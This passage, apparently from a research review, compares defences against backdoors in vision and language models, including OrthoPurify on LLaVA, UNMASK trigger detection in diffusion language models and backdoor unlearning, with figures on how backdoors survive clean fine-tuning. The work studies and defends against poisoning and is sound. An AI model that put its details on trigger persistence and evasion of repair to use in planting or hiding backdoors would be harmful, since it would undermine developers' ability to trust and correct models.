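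2. Fine-tune the public weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples to get a rough benign update.
3. Find the ten main directions of each update and compare the two sets. Any suspect direction at an angle of more than 50° to the benign ones counts as "hijacked".
4. Remove the hijacked directions, the columns of a matrix D, from the suspect update:

W_pur = W_bd − ΔW·D·Dᵀ

Suppose fine-tuning changed the weights of a neuron like the one in the earlier worked example by 1 for smooth areas and by 5 for the checkerboard. If step 3 identifies the checkerboard direction, (0, 1), as hijacked, the projection in step 4 turns the update (1, 5) into (1, 0). This keeps the useful change and returns the trigger's weight to its public value. An NFT mask, by contrast, can only shrink both weights together.

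The method works because a few steps of clean training show the direction a benign update would take. The hijacked directions that Yang and colleagues found after two steps had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those they found using a fully trained benign model. A control experiment supports their choice of directions. Against BadNets, removing the three hijacked directions left an attack success rate of 0 per cent. Removing three of the ten main directions at random left it at 70.7 per cent on average, and removing the three most similar to benign training left it at 83.8 per cent.

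They also fine-tuned repaired models on new poisoned examples, much as in the retuning test. After Fine-Pruning or CLP, 50 such examples were enough to restore a high ASR. After OrthoPurify, ASR rose much more slowly. The comparison didn't include a never-poisoned model, so it's unclear whether any of the backdoor remained.

Here, an ASR of 0 per cent means that the attacker's phrase never appeared in the answers to 512 triggered pictures. Yang and colleagues show examples of correct captions for such pictures but don't measure caption quality. A larger limitation is that OrthoPurify needs the public weights. These are available for a fine-tuned LLaVA, but a network that learned its task and its backdoor together from scratch has no public weights to subtract.

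### Defences that identify the trigger

Finding the trigger itself can also help the defender. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this called UNMASK. Masked diffusion models start with an entirely blank answer and fill in many words at once. The papers that introduced the two attacks in this study report that clean fine-tuning leaves the backdoors intact.

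UNMASK scores each token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt by multiplying how much the predicted answer changes when the token is blanked out by m/(m + c). Here c is the probability the model assigns to the token given the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability it assigns when the whole prompt is blank. Blanking out an ordinary word such as "Paris" may change the answer a lot, but the rest of the sentence makes the word more likely, which lowers its score. A trigger inserted at random scores high because it changes the answer and fits its surroundings poorly. Across 40 backdoored models, UNMASK detected 99.3 per cent of triggered prompts while flagging 5 per cent of clean ones.

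The defender then inserts the trigger t into 512 clean prompts and trains the model to answer as it would without t:

Σ KL( p(x; θ₀) ‖ p(x + t; θ) ) + Σ KL( p(x; θ₀) ‖ p(x; θ) )

Here p is the model's prediction for a blank in the answer, θ₀ are the backdoored weights, θ are the weights in training, and KL measures how much two predictions differ. The first sum is close to the ideal purification loss, but uses the model's own clean answers instead of true labels. The second preserves the model's behaviour on clean prompts. Mean ASR fell from 95 to 1 per cent, and the quality of clean answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.57 to 3.56. This is strong evidence that repair is easy once the trigger is known. But Wang and colleagues find the trigger in prompts that contain it, so the defender has to wait until someone uses it.

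Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, asked whether removing a known backdoor also removes unknown ones. They used six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three unusual words. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lower case, or produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They removed a known backdoor by training the model on ordinary text in which the backdoor's trigger appeared but had no effect.

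In Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the other kinds, with an average ASR near 100 per cent. Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's. This defence would be least likely to work against attacks like those on LLaVA, which also produce a fixed phrase. They also built all their triggers in the same way, so a real attacker's backdoor may have less in common with the developer's than these backdoors had with each other.

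Their control run, which used the same kind of text without any triggers, didn't lower the backdoors' attack success rate. At their standard settings, 20 updates cover about 84 million tokens. A model can evidently be trained on a lot of clean text without losing a backdoor, at least at the modest learning rate they used.

### Why the results are hard to compare

The table sets these results beside NFT's on CIFAR-10.

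| Repair | Model | Clean data | Extra information | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFT | image classifier, about 11 million weights | 500 images | none | 3.6% (average of 14 attacks) |
| Fine-tuning | object detectors (VOC) | 500 images | none | 94.5% (median) |
| Gradient-based head pruning | BERT | 60,570 sentences | none | 30–32% (flip rate) |
| Clean fine-tuning | LLaVA, 7 billion (captions) | 1,000 examples | none | 82.6% (average of six attacks) |
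| OrthoPurify | LLaVA, 7 billion | 64 examples | public weights | 0% |
| UNMASK | diffusion language models, mostly 7–8 billion | 512 prompts | a prompt with the trigger | 1% (mean) |

Model size can't fully explain why clean fine-tuning fails on some large models. The same fine-tuning recipe left an average ASR of 95.6 per cent on the questions given to LLaVA and 16.9 per cent on those given to Qwen3-VL, a model of similar size. The backdoors were also inserted differently. Yang and colleagues added theirs to a finished model by training a small adapter, while the CIFAR-10 networks learned theirs along with the classification task. A successful attack can also mean a wrong class, a missing object or a particular phrase, and each of these occurs by accident at a different rate.

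The two most effective defences of large models in the table both used information that NFT does not use. No experiment here compares defenders of the same large model who differ only in whether they have clean data alone, the public weights or the trigger. It is therefore unclear how much the extra information contributed.

Karim and colleagues didn't test NFT on a large language model, and none of the five later studies includes it among the defences. Adapting it would require deciding whether a mask scales an attention head, a single neuron or both, and finding a replacement for MixUp, since two sentences of different lengths have no natural way to blend. The mask floor would also need a new formula, because the published constants would make it about one ten-millionth in the last layer of a 32-layer model, too low to provide any protection. LLaVA's adapter would be a good place to start,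 because a defender could still blend the images and clean fine-tuning has already failed there.
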